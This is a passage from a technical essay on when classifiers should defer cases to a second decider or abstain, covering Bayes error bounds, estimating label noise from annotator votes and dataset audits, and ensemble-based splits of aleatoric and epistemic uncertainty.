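Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this rule is the best possible one for a cascade of two fixed models. They set a limit on the share of cases deferred, rather than a value of c, and look for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes within that limit. Under mild conditions, some value of c gives the same solution, so an operator with a fixed number of reviewers can adjust c until the workload fits.

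The result generalises one by Mozannar and Sontag, who count only mistakes and add no penalty for deferring. They also let the designer choose any model, so the best model predicts the most likely label for every input, and the best rule defers when η_max(x) ≤ η_m(x). If the expert has no side information, this condition can hold only with equality, so deferring never improves the accuracy of an ideal model. Consistent with this result, Mozannar and Sontag expect a benefit because the model has limited data or capacity, which leaves it with avoidable error, and because the expert has information the model lacks, which raises the limit.

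When a model has limited capacity, training it together with the deferral rule can work better than training them separately. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly, and a model that can only separate the labels with a straight boundary. A boundary fitted to everyone probably won't separate the labels well in either group. It is better to send the larger group to the expert and fit the boundary to the smaller one.

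In the three-group example, a cost of 0.15 produces the following results. The net figure subtracts the cost of the deferrals from the accuracy.

| Cases deferred | Number of deferrals | Accuracy | Accuracy net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| B only | 200 | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| C only | 200 | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| B and C | 400 | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 88.8% | 73.8% |

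Deferring B and C together has a net gain of zero, because the 400 reviews remove 60 mistakes and carry a penalty equal to 60 mistakes. Deferring C alone has a net gain of 3 points, but an operator who sees only the model's confidence cannot do this, because it is 0.60 in both groups. If reviewers have time for only 200 of the 400 cases and the operator picks them at random, about 100 come from C. The reviews then remove 30 mistakes and carry a penalty equal to 30 mistakes, so the net gain is again zero.

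Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that each decision that departs from the best rule adds an expected loss equal to the distance between η_m(x) − η_h(x) and c. In the example, sending a case from B to the second decider wastes 0.15. Keeping a case from C also forgoes 0.15 on average, because deferring it would have gained 0.30 at a deferral cost of 0.15.

An operator who can recognise group C but cannot tell its cases apart can do no better than defer all of them. Someone who could pick out the 78 or so cases in C that almost certainly carry label 0 would defer only those. If the second decider is right 90% of the time in each part of C, this would remove about 66 mistakes and add a deferral cost equivalent to about 12 mistakes, for a net gain of 5.4 points. But with two labels, anyone who can identify those cases doesn't need the second decider, because they can reverse the model's answer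 and be right 95% of the time without deferring. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is more useful for deferral when there are many labels, because it then doesn't reveal the correct one.

### The limit for log loss

Counting right answers ignores the quality of the probabilities themselves. Log loss measures it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. If the model reports a distribution p(x), its expected log loss at x is

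−Σ_y η_y(x) log p_y(x) = H(η(x)) + KL(η(x) ‖ p(x))

The entropy H(η(x)) is the expected log loss from reporting the true probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y η_y(x) log(η_y(x)/p_y(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

The loss of a second decider who reports a distribution q(x) has the same entropy term, so the term cancels when we subtract that loss from the model's. The gain from deferring is KL(η ‖ p) − KL(η ‖ q), which is at most KL(η ‖ p). Under the same assumption as before, deferral can therefore gain at most the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's prediction.

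In the example, the model's expected log loss is 0.971 bits in both B and C. In B all of this loss is entropy, so deferral gains nothing. In C a second decider who knew the true probabilities would reduce the loss by the epistemic part, 0.685 bits.

A case can be worth deferring under one limit but not the other. In the larger part of C, where label 1 has probability 0.95, the model already predicts the more likely label, so deferral adds no correct answers. But its reported probability of 0.60 is too low, and using the true probabilities would save 0.48 bits per case. Miscalibration has the same effect. If the model reported 0.90 throughout group B instead of 0.60, the divergence would be 0.45 bits, though no second decider could choose better labels. Recalibration would recover those bits with less effort than a review.

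Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, compares the best rules for abstention and deferral under log loss. A model that incurs a fixed loss c for abstaining should abstain when KL(η ‖ p) ≥ c − H(η), where η is the true label distribution and p is the model's prediction. This threshold falls as the label becomes more random, and if the entropy H(η) exceeds c, the model should abstain even when its probabilities are perfect. If the case instead goes to a second model that reports the true probabilities and incurs its own log loss, the entropy cancels, and the best rule is to defer when the divergence exceeds a constant.

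*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any loss function, the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the second decider's by at least c. Removing the second decider's loss from the objective turns the problem into abstention, because the objective then ignores how well anyone handles the cases the model passes on.

### Chow's rule for abstention

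The standard rule for abstention long predates the research on deferral. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read characters blurred by poor printing or by noise in the device. One of Chow's criteria was to minimize errors at a given rejection rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit a 1970 paper by Chow with the version that assigns a loss to abstaining. If the loss is ε for abstaining and 1 for a mistake, the best policy is to name the most likely label when 1 − η_max(x) is below ε and to abstain when it is above.

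For two labels and a cost of 0.2, this means abstaining whenever the probability of label 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. Once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, the rule predicts label 1 whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

An operator who can't say how bad an abstention is compared with an error can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both versions lead to the same kind of strategy, which answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold. When several cases lie exactly on the threshold, the strategy may have to choose among them at random. For a fixed, imperfect classifier, the threshold applies to the classifier's own chance of being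 wrong, 1 − η_h(x).

In the example, the model is wrong 2% of the time in A and 40% of the time in both B and C. If the penalty for abstaining is between those values, an operator who sees only the model's report abstains on B and C. The system then answers 600 cases and gets 588 right, which is 98% accuracy at 60% coverage.

That error rate of 2% is far below the Bayes error of 10.2% because the Bayes error is an average over all 1,000 cases, and abstention leaves the noisiest ones out of the count. Deferral still counts them, so its error rate cannot fall below 10.2% under the assumption about the second decider.

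Abstention and deferral also differ in that label noise is a reason to abstain but not to defer. Dropping either B or C alone raises accuracy on the remaining 800 cases to 88.5%, but deferring B gains no correct answers, while deferring C gains 60.

The contrast is even sharper when the model knows the true probabilities, as Chow's original rule assumes. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, call this case "aleatoric" rejection because noise is the only uncertainty left. Such a model is right 95% of the time in C, so with an abstention cost of 0.2 it answers in C and abstains only in B, where deferral was already useless. Deferring to a second decider who sees the same input would gain nothing.

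Franc and Paplham propose a different rule, which is to abstain when the expected regret exceeds a fixed cost. This is close to the best deferral rule when the second decider always names the most likely label. Then η_m(x) equals η_max(x), so the best rule defers when η_max(x) − η_h(x) > c, a threshold on the regret alone.

### Why the two rules are easy to confuse

Chow's rule is a special case of the deferral rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that abstention corresponds to a second decider who predicts the label perfectly. Setting η_m(x) to 1 turns the condition η_m(x) − η_h(x) > c into 1 − η_h(x) > c, which is Chow's rule for a fixed classifier. When labels are noisy, nobody who sees only x can always be right, so an operator who defers by Chow's rule is assuming an impossible second decider. This error is harmless if labels are nearly deterministic and the second decider is close to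 perfect, but it becomes serious when many of the low-confidence cases resemble group B.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers classify rejections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike the training data, from *ambiguity rejection*, for regions where the model cannot recover the correct relationship between input and label. Ambiguity rejection includes cases where the labels overlap because the relationship is partly random, and cases where the model class is too simple, as when a straight boundary has to separate labels that follow a curve. More training data helps in neither case, and the distinction may not matter to an operator who abstains. But a larger model can learn the curve, though it still cannot predict the random part.

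The survey's formal definition of a perfect rejector suits deferral and would separate it from abstention. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this rejector as a measure of the distance between the model and the true relationship, which for random labels is the true probability η(x). A model that reports exactly 0.60 in group B has a distance of zero, so by this measure there is nothing to reject. Yet the survey's first example of ambiguity is overlapping labels, which are a reason to abstain.

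A system can offer both options and choose the one with the lower expected loss for each group. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake, 0.30 for leaving a case unanswered and 0.15 for a review. These values give the following expected loss per case.

| Group | Model answers | Abstain | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to answer A, abstain on B and defer C, which gives a total loss equal to 122 mistakes over the 1,000 cases. Abstaining on both B and C gives a loss of 132, and deferring both gives 172, the same as letting the model answer everything. With these penalties, the best plan is only modestly better than abstaining on both groups, and the operator must be able to tell B from C to use it.

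## Measuring the noise in the labels

Deferral can gain at most the model's error rate minus the Bayes error. A test set gives the model's error rate, but the Bayes error depends on η(x), which nobody observes. An operator can still estimate the Bayes error from the labels alone, before training a model or hiring a reviewer.

### Averaging soft labels

A *soft label* is a distribution over labels for one input, usually the shares of many annotators' votes. For two labels and n inputs with exact soft labels η₁, …, ηₙ, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error as

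(1/n) Σ min(η_i, 1 − η_i)

The formula requires neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated probabilities without using patient records. The estimate is correct on average, and its random error shrinks as the number of cases grows. At least 95% of the time, it lies within 2.1 percentage points of the true value with 1,000 cases and within 0.7 points with 10,000.

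Real soft labels are rarely exact. If five annotators vote on a case from group B, where η(x) is 0.60, the formula gives one of three values.

| Split of the votes | Probability | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 8.8% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 33.6% | 0.20 |
| 3–2 | 57.6% | 0.40 |

The average is 0.298, although the true value is 0.40, so the best achievable accuracy looks like 70% when it is 60%. The estimate is too low because the formula always counts the minority votes as errors, even when the less likely label is ahead by chance. The average is always zero with one vote and rises to 0.395 with 50 votes.

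For the whole three-group example, five votes per case give an average Bayes error estimate of 8.1%, while the true value is 10.2%. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from group B. The model's error rate is 17.2%, so deferral appears able to reduce it by 9.1 points when the limit is 7.0. The operator may spend money trying to achieve a reduction beyond that limit.

Collecting more votes on fewer cases can be better. Suppose the operator can collect 5,000 votes. Five votes on each of 1,000 random cases give an estimate of 8.1% on average, with a standard error of 0.4 points, so the result looks precise but is wrong. Fifty votes on each of 100 cases give 10.1% on average, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

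### How large the bias can be

Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate from m votes is never too high on average, and that one case lowers it by at most

η(1 − η) / (m |2η − 1|)

For a case with η = 0.98 and five votes, this bound is 0.004. It grows without limit as η approaches one half, where a second bound, √(π/2m), applies instead. The second bound shrinks more slowly as votes are added, so the cases with η closest to one half need the most votes.

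Evaluating the first bound requires knowing η, so Ushio and colleagues also derive a version that needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of the best existing model. For 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, they find a bias of at most 0.00276. The earlier bound from Ishida and colleagues was 0.557, which is uninformative because the Bayes error for two labels cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is small in absolute terms, but it is more than five times the 0.0005 error rate of the model used as the upper limit, so a bias that large could still matter in a comparison with such a model.

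Ishida and colleagues remove the bias when someone knows which label is more likely for each case. They average the share of votes against that label, and one vote per case is enough. Without that knowledge, an operator can compute a second estimate by predicting each vote from the majority of the other votes on the same case and measuring how often the prediction is wrong. This estimate tends to be too high, because no prediction can beat the Bayes error on average. With five votes per case, it is 11.8% in the three-group example, and the true 10.2% lies between it and the original, biased estimate.

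### Votes from a different process

Collecting more votes cannot correct soft labels that come from the wrong process. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers searched the internet for each class name, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and then asked people to remove mislabelled ones. The labels therefore come largely from searches that returned full-size pictures. For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 votes on each of the 10,000 test images from annotators who saw only the shrunken picture and had to choose among all ten classes.

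Ishida and colleagues sorted the ten classes into two groups in four ways, including animals against artifacts. They then compared the Bayes error estimated from CIFAR-10H with the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images. The network's error was below the estimated Bayes error in all four cases, which should be impossible.

They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, which contains copies of some training images. To check, they tested it on a version of the test set with the copies replaced, and then on an entirely new test set built to resemble the original. The network's error rose on both but stayed below the estimate.

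The better explanation was that the votes came from a harder task. People who see a blurry 32-pixel picture disagree more often than the original labelling process would, which raises the estimated Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues confirmed this by drawing new test labels from the CIFAR-10H votes 20 times and scoring the network against them. The network's error was then equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

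Repeated labels must be collected the same way as the originals, with the same input, question and kind of annotator. If the repeated labels are noisier than the originals, the estimated limit on deferral will be too low, and an operator may reject a second decider who would have helped.

Ishida and colleagues avoided the mismatch with Fashion-MNIST-H, a set of votes they collected on small images of clothing. They scored a network against labels drawn from those same votes. Its error was 3.85%, and the estimated Bayes error was 3.48%. On that task, a second decider who sees the same images could remove only about 0.4 percentage points of error.

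Small changes to the question can also change annotators' answers. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, cite evidence that annotators answer differently when they select the images that contain a given class than when they select the class for a given image. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected at least 11 votes per object for four data sets, showing annotators a suggested class for each object. In some data sets, this raised the share of votes for the suggested class compared with a sample collected without suggestions, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Where the effect occurs, annotators seem more certain than they are, which lowers the estimated Bayes error.

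### Calibrating the soft labels

An operator who has distorted soft labels and one original label per case can try to correct the soft labels by calibrating them against the originals. Ushio and colleagues warn that calibration alone does not guarantee a correct estimate of the Bayes error. If the two labels are equally common, soft labels of 0.5 for every case are calibrated but give an estimate of 0.5, even when the true Bayes error is zero.

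The same problem affects any estimate of the Bayes error from a classifier's own probabilities. If a two-label model is calibrated, the average of min(p, 1 − p) over its reported probabilities p equals its error rate. An operator who used that average as the Bayes error would always conclude that the model has no avoidable error. In the three-group example, the estimate would be 17.2%, and deferral would look useless.

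*Isotonic calibration* works under a stronger condition, which is that the soft labels rank the cases correctly, so that a case with a higher η(x) always has a higher soft label. The method sorts the cases by soft label and fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the smallest squared distance from the original labels. The operator then averages min(p, 1 − p) over the fitted probabilities. Ushio and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as data accumulate, even if the soft labels' values are badly distorted. If the soft labels also contain random noise, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the noise's standard deviation.

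For CIFAR-10, the condition would hold if shrinking the pictures made annotators less certain without changing how the pictures ranked by their likelihood of showing an animal. Ushio and colleagues calibrated the CIFAR-10H votes against the original labels and obtained far lower and more plausible estimates. But like any other recalibration, the method cannot separate groups B and C if the soft labels are the model's own probabilities.

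The true Bayes error of a real data set is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues compared calibration methods with a test called FeeBee, which adds known amounts of label noise and checks whether the estimates rise accordingly. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best methods on most data sets. Sorting the soft labels into bins was less dependable. On Fashion-MNIST, its error score more than tripled when the number of bins went from 10 to 25.

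Ishida and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn reviewers' average scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into probabilities of acceptance. From these they estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This error limits only predictions based on the average score alone.

### When each case has one label

Many data sets have only one label per case. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) shows how to bound the Bayes error from such data. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each case the label of the most similar case in the data. With unlimited data, the neighbour has almost the same η(x), so its label acts like a second, independent draw from the same distribution. Two such labels differ with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)).

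If R is the average of that quantity and R* is the Bayes error, then for two labels

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 18% of the time. The Bayes error R* is then at most 18%, and solving 2R*(1 − R*) = 0.18 gives its lower bound, 10%. The Bayes error is 10% if every case has a 10% chance of carrying the less likely label, and 18% if 36% of cases are equally likely to carry either label and the rest are certain. These two situations call for different deferral rules, but the nearest-neighbour error rate alone cannot distinguish them.

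In the three-group example, a nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong 13.9% of the time if it had unlimited data and its inputs separated the two parts of group C. The bounds are then 7.5% and 13.9%, and the true value of 10.2% lies between them.

The lower bound can be too high if the measure of similarity is poor. If the operator searches for neighbours using the small model's internal features, which mix the two parts of C, the rule is wrong 21.6% of the time and the lower bound becomes 12.3%, which exceeds the true Bayes error. Limited data can have the same effect, because the nearest case may not be very similar. An operator should try several sets of features and distrust a high bound that comes from only one of them.

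With two independent labels for the same case, there is no need to find a neighbour. If two annotators disagree on 18% of cases, the same formula gives a Bayes error between 10% and 18%, so the best achievable accuracy is between 82% and 90%. The annotators' 82% agreement rate is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, although researchers often treat it as a ceiling.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. For each case, two simulated annotators chose labels at random using the same probabilities, and a simple model learned from their labels. The model's F1, a score that penalizes missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. The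 model always chose the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes chose the other one. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above the agreement between annotators.

### Slips and stable opinions

A vote count mixes the effects of chance, legitimate disagreement and recording mistakes. Asking the same person twice helps separate careless answers from settled views. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines an annotator's *primary label* as the label they would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. It estimates how often an answer differs from the primary label, using data sets that repeat some questions as attention checks.

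Suppose people who answer a question twice change their answer 18% of the time. If slips, meaning answers that differ from a person's settled view, are independent and equally common across people and questions, then 10% of answers are slips, since 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. If 60% of votes call a comment toxic, the share of people whose settled view is "toxic" is (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 62.5%. Removing the slips therefore raises the best achievable accuracy on this comment by only 2.5 points, from 60% to 62.5%. The remaining 37.5% error comes from people who disagree with the majority.

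Gordon and colleagues find that disagreement dominates in tasks of this kind. Toxicity classifiers had a reported ROC AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against labels that combined several people's votes. Even a classifier that predicts every combined label perfectly reaches only 0.73 when scored against each person's primary label. The same correction changes scores little for object recognition. An operator who serves individual readers should use the lower figure as the ceiling, while one who enforces a panel's majority view may use the higher one.

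Asking one person the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal errors that the person makes every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing influences such as fatigue. Its example of a difficult item is an ambiguous health claim that two annotators misjudge in the same way. More votes from similar people would make that answer look certain, so finding the error requires an outside reference such as a specialist or a laboratory result.

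*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie et al., 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 annotations per example for language-inference tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. That is enough to estimate how annotators split on a single example. With 100 votes, an observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 22 points for five votes.

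Two of its three parts contain only examples on which exactly three of the five original annotators agreed, so they are useful for studying disagreement but unsuitable for estimating the Bayes error of the full data sets, which also contain many easy examples. A 3–2 split also doesn't prove that an item is contested. With two labels, it occurs in 58% of cases when η = 0.60 and still occurs in 8% when η = 0.90.

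### Audits of whole data sets

An audit compares the recorded labels with a more careful judgement. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten test sets. They used confident learning, which flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, and then asked people to check the flagged cases. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

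A dataset can contain many unflagged label errors. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven students spent about two years reviewing all 400,000 labels in a standard collection of scanned documents. They judged 10.5% of the labels wrong. About 5.2% of documents fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fit several.

Yet the best model's reported error on this collection is only 1.2%. This error can be far below the rate of wrong labels because the mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn. For example, 84% of the documents that the reviewers moved out of the "letter" category were memos. A model trained on the same labels learns to call such memos letters, so confident learning doesn't flag them. Copies of test documents in the training set also lower the reported error.

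The share of wrong labels is therefore not the Bayes error, because a mistake that always happens on the same kind of document doesn't make the label vary for a fixed input. Such mistakes still distort the measured value of deferral, as the clerks' one-sided mistakes did in the earlier example. On the 3.8% of documents that belong in another category, a model that has learned the filing habits matches the recorded labels more often than a careful reviewer does.

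ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows a similar pattern. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none. They then rescored models, counting any class present in the image as correct. The original labels had understated the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, which rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, stayed at about 91.4%.

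Audits can also show that cases which seem hard are actually mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 66 image classifiers all failed on 1,892 ImageNet images. Of those with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images, even though images that every classifier fails on look like ideal candidates for a stronger second decider. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present. An operator with a small budget for checking labels would find many mistakes by starting with the cases that every model misses, but could not use their label error rate to estimate the rate for the whole set.

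Even careful relabelling leaves some doubt about which labels are wrong. Guo compared the new ImageNet labels with an earlier human relabelling, and their judgements of whether the original label was right matched for only 86% of images. The share of wrong labels was 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other, a gap of 4.6 points, which is larger than many of the gains an operator might hope to get from deferral.

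## Estimating a model's ignorance from disagreement among models

Repeated labels and audits can show how much noise a data set contains, but an operator also has to choose which new, unlabelled cases to defer. The usual approach is to obtain several models that fit the training data and compare their predictions for each case. If they give very different probabilities, most of them must be wrong, and a better-informed decider might know the right one. If they all give 0.60, the method attributes the uncertainty to noise.

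*JUCAL* compares consulting several models to asking several doctors about the same patient. The uncertainty is aleatoric if each doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if they make confident diagnoses that contradict each other.

### Where the models come from

The method comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of its weights. Training updates the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Each draw from the posterior is a network with its own prediction, so many draws give a second-order distribution for every input.

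Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers use substitutes. For a *deep ensemble*, developers train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. *Monte Carlo dropout* uses one trained network and switches off a random selection of its internal units on each run, so repeated runs on the same input give different predictions. The *Laplace approximation* places a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. Below, a *member* means one network in an ensemble, one dropout run, or one draw of weights from the Laplace distribution.

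### Splitting the entropy of the average

Suppose M members report the distributions p₁, …, p_M for a case, and their average is p̄. The standard split is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the members' average entropy, is the aleatoric estimate. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing a single model removes any uncertainty about η(x), so the entropy in its prediction must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which model is right, the method averages over them. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members agree and grows as their predictions move apart.

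For every case in group C of the three-group example, 61.1% of an ideal ensemble's members would assign label 1 a probability of 0.95, and the others 0.05. Their average is 0.60. As calculated earlier, the total uncertainty is 0.971 bits, of which 0.286 bits are the members' average entropy and 0.685 bits are the mutual information. In group B, every member would assign label 1 a probability of 0.60, so the average entropy is 0.971 bits and the mutual information is zero. An operator with this ensemble could therefore defer C and keep B, which was impossible with the reported probability alone.

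### A different measure for each loss

Entropy is only one way to measure the split. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes a family of measures based on proper scoring rules, losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting their true beliefs. For any such loss, total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Log loss gives the entropy split. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all labels, gives twice the variance split when there are two labels. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, splits the expected error rate.

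| Loss, for a case in group C | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.971 | 0.286 | 0.685 |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.095 | 0.385 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The zero-one version has a direct meaning for deferral because it equals the expected gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the label the ensemble predicts. If the members represent the plausible values of η(x) correctly, the average of this expected gap over all cases is the ensemble's avoidable error. The gap is zero whenever the members agree on the label, even if they disagree about its probability.

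Hofman and colleagues found that the best measure depends on the task. For abstention, they proved that it is optimal to reject the cases with the highest expected loss first, so the right score is total uncertainty under the loss used for evaluation. Mutual information was best at recognising inputs from outside the training distribution. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, with a ROC AUC of 0.860 using mutual information and 0.762 using the zero-one measure. In active learning, where a model selects the cases for people to label next, the zero-one epistemic measure needed the fewest labels.

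Deferral resembles active learning because both use resources to obtain information that may change the predicted label. An operator who judges a system by its accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the zero-one measure, although mutual information is far more common.

### Networks that report their own ignorance

An *evidential network* replaces the ensemble with a single network that outputs a distribution over η(x). With two labels this is usually a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of past observations. Beta(6, 4) and Beta(600, 400) both have a mean of 0.60, but the first puts most of its probability between about 0.3 and 0.9, and the second between about 0.57 and 0.63. The method takes little compute to run, but the training data contain labels but not η(x), so the network has to learn the right spread indirectly.

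Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that minimising a loss on labels does not reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty. For Group C, suppose the training loss is the log loss averaged over the distribution that the network reports. The honest report, with weight 0.611 on 0.95 and 0.389 on 0.05, has an expected loss of 2.10 bits. A false report that η(x) is certainly 0.60 has an expected loss of only 0.971 bits, so training pushes the network towards reporting no epistemic uncertainty. If the loss instead depends only on the mean of the reported distribution, both reports have the same loss, and the labels give no information about the spread.

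Developers usually add a regularisation term to keep the distribution from collapsing. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) cites several analyses that found this term largely controls the estimated epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. An operator might still use them to rank cases, but can't meaningfully compare them with the cost of a review.

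### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Even with a perfect set of members, we still have to choose an uncertainty measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed axioms that such a measure should satisfy and concluded that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. One axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest under complete ignorance. Mutual information violates it by assigning more epistemic uncertainty to the trick coin than to a coin whose bias could be anything, although that order is more useful for deferral.

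Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all plausible probabilities shift by an equal amount. Suppose two equally plausible models give label 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in one case, and 0.8 and 1.0 in another. The variance is 0.01 in both cases, but the mutual information is higher in the second (0.108 bits) than in the first (0.029 bits). This is the wrong order for deferral, because learning which model is right raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 60% in the first case but doesn't change it in the second, where label 1 is the better answer under both models.

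Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, list a further violation, that mutual information may not rise when the plausible probabilities spread out around the same mean. This seems mistaken, because spreading the predictions leaves the entropy of the average unchanged and lowers the members' average entropy, so mutual information, the difference between the two, must grow. Hofman and colleagues derive the same result for every loss that a forecaster minimises on average only by reporting their true beliefs, such as log loss and the Brier score.

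*Subjective Risk Decomposition* defends the existing measures by rejecting the demand that they satisfy a set of axioms. It derives both terms from the choice of loss, so entropy and variance can rank cases differently without contradicting each other. This defense works for deferral, where the loss is usually known.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

A more practical test is whether the two estimates carry different information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and evidential networks. They computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet,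 and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is expected even if they are split perfectly. In the three-group example, their true values have a rank correlation of 0.40, because the 600 easy cases in A are low in both. ImageNet also contains fewer training images in the regions where images are ambiguous, so both kinds of uncertainty are higher there. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below what they observed.

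They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, as an epistemic score should be. The high correlations therefore come from how the methods split uncertainty, not from the images alone.

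With a correlation near 1, ranking cases by the epistemic estimate selects almost the same cases as ranking them by the aleatoric one, so an operator who defers by the epistemic estimate sends noisy cases like those in B to the second decider along with those in C. Kirchhof and colleagues also report that, in these experiments, the epistemic estimates predicted human disagreement about as well as the aleatoric ones did.

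The benchmark covers only two image data sets, and its models had converged on large training sets, which may leave little epistemic uncertainty to detect. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of conditions and mention a follow-up by de Jong and others that used smaller training sets.

### When all members make the same mistake

Disagreement among models cannot reveal an error they all share. Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into variation between trained models and *bias*, the distance between the average model and the truth. The standard split counts only the variation. Bias arises when the model class is too simple, but also when a flexible network has limited data or strong regularisation.

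Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on regression, where the model predicts a number. Their artificial data follow a rapidly oscillating curve with almost no noise on the left and a smooth curve with a lot of noise on the right. Each network in a deep ensemble predicted both the value and the size of the noise. On the left, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations. Because their predictions agreed, the epistemic estimate was low, and their errors inflated their noise estimates instead. The same problem appeared with other methods and on a real data set.

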